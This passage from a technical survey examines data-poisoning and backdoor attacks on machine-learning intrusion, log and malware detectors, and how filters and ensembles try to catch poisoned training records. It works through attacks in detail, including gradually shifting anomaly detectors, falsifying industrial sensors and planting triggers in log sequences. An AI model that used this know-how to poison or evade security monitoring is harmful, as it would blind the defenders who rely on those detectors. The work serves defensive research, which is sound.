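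It is hard to draw a more exact conclusion from the comparison, because Wulnye and colleagues do not state what share of the training data they poisoned and show the results after poisoning only as charts. Label flipping may have done the most damage only because they flipped more labels than they altered features. It is also unclear whether the test records stayed clean. If a fifth of the test labels were wrong, even a perfect model would score only 80%. Their copy of CICIoT2023 has 1,048,575 records, exactly the number that fits below a header row in an Excel sheet, so they may have worked with a truncated file.

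The ranking of the models seems to contradict the network study by Severi and colleagues, in which gradient boosting was easier to poison than the neural network. Both results are plausible because the attacks had different aims. A tree can isolate odd records in a leaf, which protects its overall accuracy against scattered bad records, but a backdoor relies on the same ability. A company that chose tree-based models because they tolerate noisy data would gain no protection against backdoors and might become more vulnerable to them.

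### Host logs, sandbox traces and provenance graphs

Many detectors use records of what happens inside a computer. Some use operating system event logs, which list the commands and programs that ran, or sandbox traces, which list the system functions that a suspicious file called. Others use provenance graphs, which connect each process to the files it read, the processes it started and the addresses it contacted. No published experiment seems to have planted a backdoor in a supervised classifier trained on any of these data types. The nearest studies attack the detector after training, attack a different kind of model, or discuss poisoning without trying it.

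Trizna, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells*, trained supervised classifiers to recognise Linux commands that misuse legitimate tools to give an outsider control of a computer. They generated the malicious half of the training data from templates, so an attacker could influence only the benign half. That half consists of about 266,000 distinct commands that ran on a company network of roughly 50,000 computers within two hours. Any malicious command that ran there during that time would have entered the training set as benign, unless someone removed it.

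Flooding the log with copies of the same command would not help the attacker much, because Trizna and colleagues kept only one copy of each command. To poison 0.1% of their training set, an attacker would need about 530 different commands containing the trigger. That does not sound difficult for someone who already controls one of the computers, but it is untested. Trizna and colleagues examined only evasion, and found that disguised commands could reduce the detection rate to zero for two of their models that had not trained on similar disguises.

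*Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (2021) considers poisoning more directly. It describes a detector of malicious commands that picks unusual samples for analysts to label. The security software protects its records against tampering, but an attacker could still run commands that end up with a benign label. The paper leaves open how many customers' computers this would take. It also mentions that an attacker could run many strange but harmless commands before the attack, so that analysts with limited time are less likely to investigate the malicious one.

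*Tarallo* (2025) studies evasion using sandbox traces. It changes working malware so that an existing model no longer classifies the sequence of system calls as malicious, and it does not alter the training data. *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (2018) concerns the training stage, but clustering groups malware by similarity and does not determine whether a file is harmful.

The most direct measurements are for provenance graphs. In *MirGuard*, Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) altered 10%, 20% or 50% of the nodes and edges in the training graphs. The F1 scores of three earlier detectors fell from 0.95–0.97 to about 0.80 at 10%, and to 0.52–0.63 at 50%. Their own system, which trains on distorted copies of the graph, still scored 0.90 at 50%. However, these detectors look for anomalies, and the alterations contained no trigger. Sang and colleagues also consider changes on the largest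 scale hard to carry out in practice. The network results suggest that a backdoor would need far fewer changes, and the experiment does not show whether a detector that tolerates widespread noise would also resist a small, consistent pattern.

Evidence was already lacking in 2023, when *Kairos*, which presents another provenance-based detector, identified only one earlier system whose designers had tested it in depth against poisoning. *Kairos* also criticizes a test of another system, ShadeWatcher, and the criticism applies more widely. ShadeWatcher's designers included one day of attack activity in the training data and found that the system still detected an attack the next day. The two days' attacks differed, so the result provides little evidence about an attacker who teaches the detector to accept the same activity they will use later.

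*Backdoor Attack against One-Class Sequential Anomaly Detection Models* (2024) presents a backdoor for models that use sequences of log entries instead of provenance graphs and learn only the normal sequences. The attack altered a tenth of the training sequences.

Attackers could also target the step that turns host log text into numbers, which most of the network experiments did not test. Log detectors often weight each word by how rare it is across a collection of logs. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that someone who can add entries to an unlabelled collection could change these weights, and therefore the features of every other record, without changing any labels. Its experiments assume that the logs and labels are trustworthy, and it leaves poisoning to later work.

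## Can a detector that learns normal behaviour be shifted gradually?

Operators usually retrain detectors of normal behaviour on recent records that raised no alarm. An attacker can add unusual records that fall just within what the detector accepts. The retrained detector then accepts records that are slightly more unusual, and the attacker adds those next. After enough rounds, the detector may accept an attack that it would have flagged at the start.

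Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how many steps this takes for one of the simplest detectors of this kind. It averages its $n$ training records to get a centre $c$, and it raises an alarm for any record $x$ that is farther than a fixed radius $r$ from the centre:

$$\|x - c\| > r.$$

Suppose the detector in the invented office uses a single feature, the bytes sent per 30-second window, with a centre of 3,500 and a radius of 2,500, so it accepts anything between 1,000 and 6,000 bytes. An intruder wants to copy out data at 13,500 bytes per window, which is three radii beyond the upper limit.

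### How many records does it take?

The most useful record for the intruder is the most extreme one that the detector still accepts. Suppose the centre is the average of 1,000 records and the detector accepts up to 2,500 bytes above it, which is 6,000 bytes at the start. If the intruder sends 6,000 bytes in the first window, the average rises by 2,500/1,001, or about 2.5 bytes, so the intruder can send about 6,002.5 bytes in the next window.

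If the detector keeps all its old records, the $j$-th addition is one record among $n + j$ and moves the centre by $r/(n+j)$. After $k$ additions, the total shift is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{r}{n+j} \approx r \ln\left(1 + \frac{k}{n}\right).$$

Kloft and Laskov prove that the right-hand side is an upper limit on the shift, so a shift of $D$ radii takes about $n(e^D - 1)$ records. This number grows exponentially with $D$ because each new record has less effect than the one before.

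A detector that never forgets also adapts more and more slowly to real changes, which defeats the purpose of retraining. The alternative is to keep the number of records at $n$. If each new record replaces an average old one, every addition moves the centre by $r/n$, and a shift of $D$ radii takes only $nD$ records. For $n = 1{,}000$:

| Shift needed (radii) | Records needed, all old ones kept | Records needed, average one replaced |
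|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | about 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 10 | about 22 million | 10,000 |

At one window every 30 seconds, the intruder would need 25 hours to shift the detector by three radii if the detector discards old records, and between six and seven days if it keeps them.

Other ways of dropping records are no safer. Removing a random record gives the same result on average, and removing the oldest is just as predictable for the attacker. Kloft and Laskov expected better protection from removing the old record closest to the new one, since this preserves the variety of the data. But in their simulations, the shift still grew in proportion to the number of added records, and it grew faster when there were more features.

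The calculation assumes that the attacker knows the centre and the radius, can produce a record at any point, and supplies every new record. Kloft and Laskov tested how well the calculation holds for real web requests, using 2,950 harmless requests and 20 types of attack. The attacker could only approximate the ideal records by joining pieces of real requests, and the results were long and conspicuous. The centre moved about half as fast as in the formula for replacing an average record. Even so, the number of added requests an attack needed was never more than 35% of the training set's size of 250.

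The attacks needed so few requests because they were barely abnormal. In a later test with 1,000 training requests, they lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii beyond the limit. At that distance, the two columns in the table are almost the same, so keeping every old record would hardly have helped.

### When most records come from someone else

An intruder with one computer in a busy office supplies only a small share of the new records. Call this share $\nu$. When the centre has moved by $D$ radii, each of the intruder's records still pushes it forward by $r/n$, while each harmless record pulls it back by $Dr/n$ on average. The two effects balance when $\nu = (1-\nu)D$, so the expected shift can never exceed

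$$D_{\max} = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu},$$

which is the number of attacker records per harmless record. If the intruder controls one of 41 equally active computers, the limit is 1/40 of a radius, or about 63 bytes, no matter how long the attack continues. This is a much stronger guarantee than the exponential cost. It also shows what slower updates can do. With a larger $n$, the centre takes longer to reach its final position, but that position stays the same.

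The limit assumes that the detector keeps accepting every harmless record, which Kloft and Laskov themselves call an artificial assumption. As the centre moves, some harmless records fall outside the radius. They cause false alarms, and because the detector no longer trains on them, they stop pulling the centre back. According to the formula, the intruder would need 75% of all records to move the centre by three radii. But once the centre has moved by more than two radii, the detector accepts none of the original harmless records, so a smaller share might be enough.

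Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second control. If the false positive rate rises above a set level $\alpha$, the operator restores an earlier version of the model and stops updating it for a while. The limit then becomes

$$D_{\max} = \frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

With an attacker share of 5% and $\alpha$ at 0.5%, this gives 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 under the artificial assumption.

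For the 20 types of web attack, the calculated share of traffic that an attacker would need ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. In a simulation of an attack with a calculated share of 15.2%, the attacker failed when supplying 14% of the requests and succeeded at 16%. Few attackers could supply a sixth of the traffic to a popular website, but one visitor could easily do so on a little-used server. Capping each source's contribution would help there if the attacker cannot use many addresses.

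### Robust estimates and ANTIDOTE

Replacing the mean with a statistic that is less sensitive to extreme values, such as the median, might seem to solve the problem. Whether it does depends on how the attacker's records get in. Suppose the 1,000 training windows are spread evenly between 1,000 and 6,000 bytes, and the attacker adds 50 more:

| Added windows | Shift of the mean | Shift of the median |
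|---|---|---|
| 50 windows of 90,000 bytes | 4,119 bytes | about 125 bytes |
| 50 windows of 6,000 bytes | 119 bytes | about 125 bytes |

The median is far better if the company trains on everything it records, because extreme records can then enter the data. It offers no advantage if the detector has already removed extreme records and the attacker uses records that the detector accepts.

Rubinstein and colleagues studied a detector for which extreme records are the main danger. It monitors traffic volumes on the links of a large network, many of which rise and fall together over the day. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in feature space along which the records vary most, and the detector treats variation along these as normal. It raises an alarm if a record deviates too much in any other direction. The attacker poisons it by sending irregular bursts of junk traffic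 along the route of the planned attack. Once the records vary enough in the corresponding direction, PCA includes that direction among the normal ones. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as showing that poisoning can shift what such detectors learn to treat as normal.

ANTIDOTE, a defence that Rubinstein and colleagues published in 2009, uses a robust measure of spread to choose which directions to treat as normal. Suppose that traffic along the attacker's route normally has a variance of 1, and that PCA keeps only directions with a variance above 50. Adding bursts of 40 units to 5% of the records raises the variance to about 77, so PCA treats the direction as normal. The median distance from the median, a robust measure, rises only from 0.67 to 0.72. Rubinstein and colleagues reported that poisoning had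 little effect on the robust detector. The protection fails once more than half of the records contain bursts, because the bursts then determine the median.

### Contaminated records from a water plant

In August 2026, Ozbek and colleagues compared how 11 detectors perform when their supposedly normal training data contains attack records. They used SWaT, a public dataset from a water treatment testbed, with 449,919 records of 44 sensor and control values each. About 12% of the records come from periods when the plant was under attack.

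The researchers contaminated the training data by adding randomly chosen attack records, by adding the attack records closest to the average normal record, or by adding slight noise to some of the normal records. The number of affected records was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set. They ran every combination three times, and each time set the alarm threshold on clean validation data that included labelled attacks.

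| Detector | What it measures | F1 score, clean | Attacks missed, clean | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM auto-encoder | Error in reconstructing 30 consecutive records | 0.88 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Density around a record compared with that around its neighbours | 0.88 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Auto-encoder | Error in reconstructing one record | 0.87 | 20% | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest training record | 0.85 | 23% | 0.648 |
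| PCA | Deviation from the main directions of variation | 0.81 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Histograms | Rarity of each feature's value | 0.77 | 34% | 0.007 |
| Isolation Forest | Random splits needed to isolate a record | 0.73 | 42% | 0.000 |

Random attack records did the most damage, even in small numbers. At 1%, the F1 score of the nearest-neighbour detector fell from 0.85 to about 0.34. A detector that flagged every record would score 0.22 on this data. The added noise made little difference, but Ozbek and colleagues tested only one noise level, which was fairly low.

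The ranking makes sense given how the detectors work. If five similar attack records enter the training data, the nearest-neighbour detector accepts any later attack of that type because it lies close to them. In detectors that summarise the whole training set, such as PCA, the same five records have little effect among hundreds of thousands of others. An attacker who controls a small share of the records in the centroid model is limited for the same reason. Isolation Forest performed no worse when its training data was contaminated, but it missed 42% of the attacks even when the data was clean.

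The study probably overstates how fragile the local detectors are. Every detector except the LSTM auto-encoder used a random split of the records, so measurements taken moments apart during one attack could end up in both the training and test sets. A contaminated detector may therefore have trained on near-copies of the attacks it was tested on. An attacker can rarely plant such close copies of a future attack.

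PCA's good result is consistent with the work of Rubinstein and colleagues. Ozbek and colleagues did not design their records to create a new direction of high variance. They also scaled every feature to between 0 and 1, which limits how far any one record can pull the model. They describe their tests as contamination rather than worst-case poisoning.

### Falsified sensors

In the water plant study, attack records simply appear in the stored data. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) considers an attacker who controls one or more sensors and wants, for example, to report a low water level while a tank overflows. The detector periodically retrains only on new measurements that raised no alarm, so the attacker has to get each record past the running detector.

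The detector is an auto-encoder that reconstructs the recent measurements. At each moment, it takes the largest error across all sensors, and it raises an alarm if this error stays above a threshold $\tau$ for a whole time window. Write $g(Y)$ for the smallest of these errors in the window, so that an alarm means $g(Y) > \tau$. The attacker looks for a set of poisoned signals $D_p$ that makes the retrained model reconstruct the planned attack as accurately as possible, while satisfying

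$$g(D_p) \le \tau \quad \text{and} \quad g(D_{\text{normal}}) \le \tau.$$

The first condition lets the poisoned signals into the training data. The second means that normal operation still causes no alarms.

Kravchik and colleagues propose two algorithms for building poisoned signals. The first uses interpolation. The second retrains a copy of the detector on the poison chosen so far and checks whether the attack would now pass. If it wouldn't, the algorithm calculates how changing the next signal would affect the retrained copy and adjusts the signal in the direction that most helps the attack. When a signal raises an alarm, the algorithm goes back to the last one that didn't, adds it to the poison and continues in smaller steps. Kravchik and colleagues report that both algorithms worked on synthetic data and on real data from an industrial system.

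The second condition exposes a weakness in the control that stops updates when false alarms increase. The centroid detector accepts a single sphere of fixed size, so moving it towards an attack leaves some normal records outside. A neural network has no such restriction and can learn to accept the attack as well as everything it accepted before, so false alarms might never increase.

The attacker in this study knows an unusual amount about the detector, including its internal parameters and retraining schedule. Kravchik and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that state-sponsored groups often attack industrial systems. Keeping the schedule secret would mainly slow the attacker down, because the attacker can estimate the longest likely interval between retrainings and wait at least that long between steps.

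### Making a log sequence look normal

Log events are harder to shift gradually, because there is no halfway point between two events. *Deep Learning in Information Security* (2018) describes DeepLog, a neural network that predicts the next event in a system log and raises an alarm when the actual event differs too much from the prediction. An event that has never followed the previous one would probably raise an alarm the first time. The attacker would have to get it into the original training logs or persuade an analyst to dismiss the alarm. DeepLog learns from such feedback, so a wrongly dismissed alarm could train it to accept the event.

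One-class models judge a whole sequence at once, which gives the attacker more freedom. Deep SVDD, for example, uses a neural network to turn each sequence into a point, placing normal sequences close to a common centre. Like the centroid detector, it flags any sequence whose point is too far from that centre. OC4Seq also does this for shorter stretches within the sequence.

Cheng and Yuan attacked both models in *Backdoor Attack against One-Class Sequential Anomaly Detection Models*. They took 50 normal sequences of 40 log entries and made 200 variants of each, replacing the entries in six positions with other normal entries and leaving the other 34 unchanged. The resulting 10,000 sequences contain nothing abnormal, so an auditor would find nothing to remove. But because only those six entries vary between variants of a sequence, the model learns that they don't matter. The attacker can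 later put abnormal entries in those positions, and the 34 unchanged entries act as the trigger.

The published version of *Backdoor Attack against One-Class Sequential Anomaly Detection Models* gives the share of these sequences that each model accepted as normal. The logs come from two supercomputers, BlueGene/L and Thunderbird.

| Model and log | Clean model, 1 abnormal entry | Clean model, 6 abnormal entries | Backdoored model, 6 abnormal entries |
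|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD, BlueGene/L | 98% | 41% | 87% |
| Deep SVDD, Thunderbird | over 99% | 14% | 87% |
| OC4Seq, BlueGene/L | 100% | 33% | 82% |
| OC4Seq, Thunderbird | 80% | 0% | 11% |

The backdoor made little difference for sequences with a single abnormal entry in three of the four cases, because the clean models already missed nearly all of them. The backdoor mattered when the attacker needed several abnormal entries. Performance on ordinary sequences fell only for OC4Seq on Thunderbird, where the share of anomalies caught dropped from 83% to 71%.

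The attacker in the study is a company that trains the model for a customer, and it changes the training objective as well as the logs. Two extra terms pull the altered sequences towards the centre and keep them close to their originals. Cheng and Yuan tried leaving out either term but not both, so their results do not show whether altered logs alone are enough. The anomalies were also not intrusions. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* describes the labels in the BlueGene/L log as alert flags, so testing on it measures how well a detector finds system alerts.

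Cheng, Xu and Yuan (2025) present another attack, Blog, in *Backdoor Attack against Log Anomaly Detection Models*. Blog embeds triggers in the training logs, and they report that state-of-the-art log detectors are highly vulnerable to it.

The first column of the table also suggests a gradual attack that Cheng and Yuan did not test. If a clean model accepts sequences with one abnormal entry and is then retrained on them, the next version might accept sequences with more abnormal entries. The attacker would not need labels or control over training.

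### Fixed reference periods and real changes

The most direct defence against gradual shifts is to compare the detector with a fixed reference as well as with its previous version. An operator could save the centre from a period that analysts have checked, and block any update that would move the current centre more than half a radius from the saved one. The intruder in the office could then gain no more than 1,250 bytes, however many small steps they took.

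A narrower option is to freeze only part of the system. In *NLLog*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) weight words by their rarity. They calculate the weights once from the training data and then freeze them, so new log entries cannot change them unless the operator retrains. They do not claim full robustness to poisoning. Freezing also preserves any poison already in the training data, so that data has to be clean.

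A fixed reference becomes outdated when normal behaviour changes. Suppose the office installs a new backup program that raises the typical window from 3,500 to 7,000 bytes. The centre would have to move by 1.4 radii, but the half-radius limit prevents this, so the detector keeps flagging harmless windows until an analyst approves a new reference. Even without the limit, a detector that trains only on accepted records can follow slow changes but not sudden ones, because it rejects most windows after a sudden change and never learns from them. Stopping updates when false alarms increase also keeps the detector from adapting, because a real change in behaviour increases false alarms too.

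Never updating a detector can be worse than the poisoning this prevents. Kravchik and colleagues cite an experiment with two datasets recorded at different times on the same industrial testbed. The plant's behaviour had changed so much between recordings that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer data. Retraining on newer data solved the problem. For cloud systems, *CAShift* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that measures how well log-based detectors find attacks after normal behaviour has changed.

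Someone who knows the business can often tell a legitimate change from an attack, since a new backup program has a purchase order and an installation date, while an intruder's traffic does not. An operator could therefore automate small updates and require an analyst's approval for any that would take the model past the limit. How well this works depends on how often normal behaviour changes. If analysts have to approve a new reference every week, they may stop looking closely, and a patient attacker could move the centre by another half radius with each approval.

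## Can poisoned records be found before training?

In published experiments, filters that run before training have removed anywhere from almost none to all of the poisoned records. Removing or correcting suspect records at this stage is called sanitisation. The labels in a clean-label attack are correct, so a filter has to look for the trigger's side effects. The altered records share certain values, which may be unusual, and a model may respond to them differently than to ordinary records.

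A filter does not always have to find every poisoned record. In the naive Bayes example, 100 altered records were enough to hide a malware sample. If a filter removed 90 of them, the model would give the sample an 87% probability of being malicious, and the detector would raise an alarm. When the trigger is strong, a filter can miss far fewer records. The unrestricted 16-feature trigger worked almost as well on LightGBM at a quarter of the usual poisoning rate, so a filter that caught three out of four altered files would barely have weakened the attack.

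### Unusual records

Isolation Forest picks a random feature and a random cut between that feature's smallest and largest values, then divides the records in two. It repeats this within each part to build a tree. An unusual record ends up alone after few cuts, and the algorithm averages, over many trees, the number of cuts needed to isolate each record.

Suppose an office sends between 1,000 and 6,000 bytes in every time window except one, in which it sends 90,000. The first cut, placed at random between 1,000 and 90,000, has a 94% chance of landing above 6,000, which isolates the large window at once. A window of 3,500 bytes has close neighbours on both sides, so isolating it takes many more cuts.

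Thousands of records with the same trigger can still stand out, even though no cut on a trigger feature can separate them from each other, because each tree normally uses a random sample of only 256 records. If 2% of the records carry the trigger, the sample contains about five of them, and a few cuts can separate those five from the rest.

The number of features matters a great deal because the standard version of the algorithm stops after eight random cuts. A 17-feature trigger makes up 0.7% of EMBER's 2,351 features, so eight cuts have only about a 6% chance of using any of the trigger's features. If the defender keeps 32 important features and 8 of them belong to the trigger, the chance rises to 90%.

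This fits the malware study by Severi and colleagues. Using all features, Isolation Forest detected about 1% of the altered Windows programs, none of the altered Android apps and 12.5% of the altered PDF files. It worked on the Windows programs only after they reduced the data to the 32 most important features, assuming an attacker would target those.

### Tight groups and shared directions

Density clustering starts from a record with many close neighbours, groups it with them, then adds their neighbours, and so on until it reaches a sparse region. Altered records have the same values in the trigger features, so they should form a tight group once the defender has discarded most other features.

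Severi and colleagues used a version called HDBSCAN and required at least 3,000 records per group, or 1% of the benign files. For each record, they compared the average distance $a$ to its own group with the average distance $b$ to the nearest other group:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

A record with $a = 1$ and $b = 10$ scores 0.9, so it belongs to a compact, well-separated group. The filter then removed records with a probability that depended on this score. But harmless software also forms tight groups, for example when a dataset contains hundreds of versions of one installer. An attacker with fewer than 3,000 files could not form a group of the required size.

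The spectral signature method looks for a direction that the altered records share. It finds the direction $v$ along which the records vary most, as PCA does, and scores each record by how far it lies from the average $\mu$ in that direction:

$$\text{score}(x) = \big((x-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The defender removes the records with the highest scores. This catches the poisoned records only if the trigger moves them far enough. Suppose benign records have a variance of 1 in the trigger's direction, and the attacker shifts 2% of them by a distance $\delta$. The variance becomes $1 + 0.02 \times 0.98 \times \delta^2$, which is 1.49 for a shift of 5 and 2.96 for a shift of 10. If benign records have a variance of 2 in some other direction, the method scores records along that direction in the first case and finds the poison only in the second.

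In image recognition, defenders apply this method to the internal outputs of a trained neural network. A backdoored network reacts strongly to the trigger, so the shift is larger in these outputs than in the raw data. LightGBM has no neural network layers, so Severi and colleagues had to apply the method to the features themselves.

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes a refinement called whitening. The defender estimates the mean and spread of the clean data with robust statistics, then rescales the data so that clean records vary equally in every direction. In the example, the competing variance of 2 would shrink to 1, and even the shift of 5 would stand out.

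### What the three filters caught

Severi and colleagues tested the filters on the 17 features that an attacker can set on real programs, with 6,000 altered files. These are the results for LightGBM:

| Trigger values | Filter | Altered files removed | Benign files removed | Triggered malware missed, before | Triggered malware missed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest | Isolation Forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 41% | under 1% |
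| Rarest | HDBSCAN | 3,825 | 102,251 | 41% | 26% |
| Rarest | Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 41% | 29% |
| Combined strategy | Isolation Forest | 204 | 8,927 | 17% | 16% |
| Combined strategy | HDBSCAN | 1,607 | 115,282 | 17% | 16% |
| Combined strategy | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 17% | 21% |

Isolation Forest also removed all 6,000 altered files when the trigger used weak-evidence values. It discarded about 4% of the benign files, though that count may include the altered files, which are benign too. This loss is tolerable in size, but the filter removes rare files, so the discarded ones probably include many of the in-house programs and old versions that vendors already have too few of.

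The filters did no better than chance against the combined strategy, which copies values that occur together in real benign files. HDBSCAN discarded 38% of all benign files but only 27% of the altered ones, so discarding the same number at random would have removed more of them. Isolation Forest removed about 3% of each.

Utomo and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with stronger attacks, using malware-like files as carriers. They set Isolation Forest to flag 2% of the records. On the 2018 edition of EMBER, the combined strategy succeeded 87% of the time, and Isolation Forest flagged none of the poisoned records. On the 2024 edition, the attack succeeded 72% of the time, and Isolation Forest flagged 3% of them.

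The results were even worse for the defender when the trigger used weak-evidence values that occur together in real files. On the 2024 edition this attack succeeded 99% of the time, and Isolation Forest caught 10% of the altered records. The other filters followed the same pattern. The ranges below cover both editions:

| Filter | Altered records caught: rarest or weak-evidence values | Altered records caught: weak-evidence values found together, or values near the top of the usual range |
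|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 99.7–100% | 1–29% |
| HDBSCAN | 64–77% | 27–44% |
| Spectral signatures | 59–98% | 1–10% |

Spectral signatures did far better on the conspicuous triggers here than in the earlier study, where they caught 16% of the altered files, about as many as random removal would have. This may be because Utomo and colleagues first rescaled the features to a common spread. Without that step, a feature with huge values, such as file size in bytes, can determine the direction $v$ almost alone.

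They report success rates only for models trained on the unfiltered data, but a filter that leaves 90% or more of the altered records in place is unlikely to weaken an attack much.

### Building up a clean set from the largest cluster

All three filters judge records by their position in feature space. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) also tests how a model trained on other records responds to a suspicious group. This defence needs no data already known to be clean.

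The defense first trains a decision tree on part of the data to find the most important features. It keeps 4 of about 1,150 features for network traffic, or 16 of 2,351 for Windows programs. It then applies density clustering to the records labelled benign. Records labelled malicious can stay in the training set, because a clean-label attacker who wants malware to go undetected alters only benign records.

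Suppose this produces four clusters of invented office traffic. The defence assumes that the largest is clean and trains a model on that cluster plus all the malicious records. It then measures the model's average loss on each other cluster. If the model assigns a benign record probability $p$ of being malicious, the loss is $-\ln(1-p)$, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

| Cluster | Windows | Loss after training on A | Loss after training on A and B |
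|---|---|---|---|
| A: web browsing | 6,000 | – | – |
| B: video calls | 2,500 | 0.11 | – |
| C: nightly backups | 1,400 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| D: windows with the trigger | 100 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

B has the lowest loss, so the defence adds it to the clean set and retrains. The new model is trained on more kinds of harmless traffic and gives the backups a lower loss than before, so the defence adds C next, leaving D. The real experiments had hundreds of clusters, and the defence added 5% of them at a time and stopped at 80%.

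The defender can discard the leftover clusters or patch them. Patching replaces each suspect record's most important features with values from randomly chosen clean records. This destroys the trigger if it lies in the replaced features, and the model can still learn from the unchanged ones.

The method fails if a harmless cluster looks more like malware than the poison does. If the backups had a loss of 1.6, the defence would add D to the clean set and discard C.

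#### Results on traffic and files

The network tests used the botnet data and the full trigger from the 2023 network study, with a gradient boosting model. The malware tests used LightGBM, the two triggers whose values the attacker chooses separately, and a tenth of EMBER's labelled files.

| Data | Poisoning rate | Attack success, no defence | After discarding | After patching | False positive rate, discarding | False positive rate, patching |
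|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.1% | 51% | 0% | 0% | 0.21% | 0.08% |
| Network | 1% | 88% | 0.2% | 10% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| Network | 5% | 80% | 0% | 11% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Files | 0.5% | 25% | 6% | 26% | 2.03% | 1.65% |
| Files | 1% | 34% | 7% | 25% | 2.08% | 1.64% |
| Files | 2% | 59% | 21% | 68% | 2.13% | 1.64% |

Discarding worked well on both kinds of data. It suits the network attack especially well because that attack's trigger copies values typical of botnet traffic, so a model not trained on the poison has a high loss on the poisoned windows.

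Discarding clusters causes more false alarms than patching does. On a computer with 100,000 harmless files, a false positive rate of 2.08% means 2,080 false alarms, compared with 1,640 after patching. The discarded clusters contain the harmless files that most resemble malware, so the model can be expected to make more mistakes on such files later.

Patching barely helped on files, and at 2% poisoning the attack succeeded more often with patching than with no defence. This is probably because the suspect clusters contain many harmless files that resemble malware. Patching gives these files ordinary benign values in the important features, and the model learns that such values outweigh everything suspicious in the rest of the file. Malware with a trigger made of benign-looking values has the same mix of benign values and suspicious content. In a variant of the experiment that used the combined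 strategy at 1% poisoning, patching raised the attack's success rate from 9% to 36%.

The defence performed worst with the neural network on botnet traffic. After suspect windows were discarded, the model's F1 score was between 46% and 65%, and its false positive rate was 0.8% to 1.6%. On a computer network that produces a million harmless windows a day, it would raise between 8,000 and 16,000 false alarms a day. The gradient boosting model would raise 200 to 2,100, and its F1 score was at least 86%. The filter also missed between 11% and 32% of the altered windows for the neural network, compared with less than 3% for gradient boosting.

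#### How safe are its assumptions?

The defence assumes that the altered records cluster together, that there are few of them, and that the trigger lies in important features.

Clustering failed most clearly with the generated trigger, which fills in the less important fields with values common in benign traffic. Between 31% and 65% of these altered windows ended up in the supposedly clean set. Severi and colleagues point out that this trigger is less effective, but it still succeeded 30% to 62% of the time without any defence.

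Another method is meant to identify suspect clusters more precisely. When the model trains on a poisoned cluster, its loss on that cluster should fall unusually sharply, because the model can't learn the trigger from any other cluster. The most direct test would be to train a separate model for every cluster, but that takes a lot of computation when there are over 1,000. The method instead records how much the loss on each cluster changes when that cluster is added to the clean set, and flags the extreme cases.

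On files, discarding the flagged clusters reduced the success rate of the combined strategy at 4% poisoning from 49% to 1.5%, with a false positive rate of 2.4%. Isolation Forest had been ineffective against the same kind of trigger. On network traffic, discarding the clusters preserved the detector's accuracy but left enough poisoned records that the full trigger still succeeded 46% of the time at 1% poisoning.

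The assumption that there is little poison held at every rate tested, up to 5%. Very small amounts could be a bigger problem. Tian and colleagues poisoned a neural network with only 30 files, which may be too few to form their own cluster. The experiments on the defence also used randomly chosen carriers, so it is unclear how well it would work against malware-like ones.

The third assumption is hard for the attacker to avoid, since triggers in unimportant features rarely work. But Severi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could mix important and unimportant features. This would probably weaken the attack, but it would also make the altered records less likely to cluster. They did not test how favorable this trade-off would be for the attacker.

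Density clustering can also clean the training data of a detector that learns only from normal traffic. *Defending OC SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks* used an older algorithm, DBSCAN, and reported that accuracy on two datasets returned to about its original level or exceeded it.

### Models that disagree

Another approach is to train many models on different parts of the data and compare how they classify each record. This works if the poison affects only some of the models.

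In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues cleaned the training data of detectors that learn what normal network traffic looks like. They divided about 500 hours of traffic into slices of three to five hours and trained a small model on each. They then ran every model on every packet and removed the packets that too many models labeled abnormal. The average detection rate rose fivefold after this cleaning.

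With 100 slices of five hours, an attack that lasts eight hours can reach at most three of them. The other 97 models are trained without the attacker's records and outvote those three. The defence therefore depends more on how widely the attacker's records are spread over time than on how many there are. The 25-hour attack in the previous section would reach six slices at most. If the attacker sent the same 3,000 windows at one every five minutes, they would cover 250 hours and half the slices, and the poisoned models could win the vote.

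Cretu and colleagues recognised that long-lasting attacks would get through. They proposed that organisations exchange models of the traffic they had removed, so that one site could identify an attack that another had learned to accept. An attacker would then have to make the attack resemble the normal traffic of every participating site.

The method also removes rare harmless traffic, such as the random parts of web cookies. Cretu and colleagues intended this, because such data carries little information about normal behaviour. Removing rare harmless programs would do a malware classifier more harm than good, because it needs them in its training data.

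Nested Training adapts the idea to classifiers. *Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems* (Ho, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) used an ensemble of models trained on different subsets of the data. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) explains why this can expose poison. Modified models tend to agree about an ordinary file, because many features support the verdict, but they disagree more about a file whose verdict depends on a trigger, because some modifications disrupt the backdoor.

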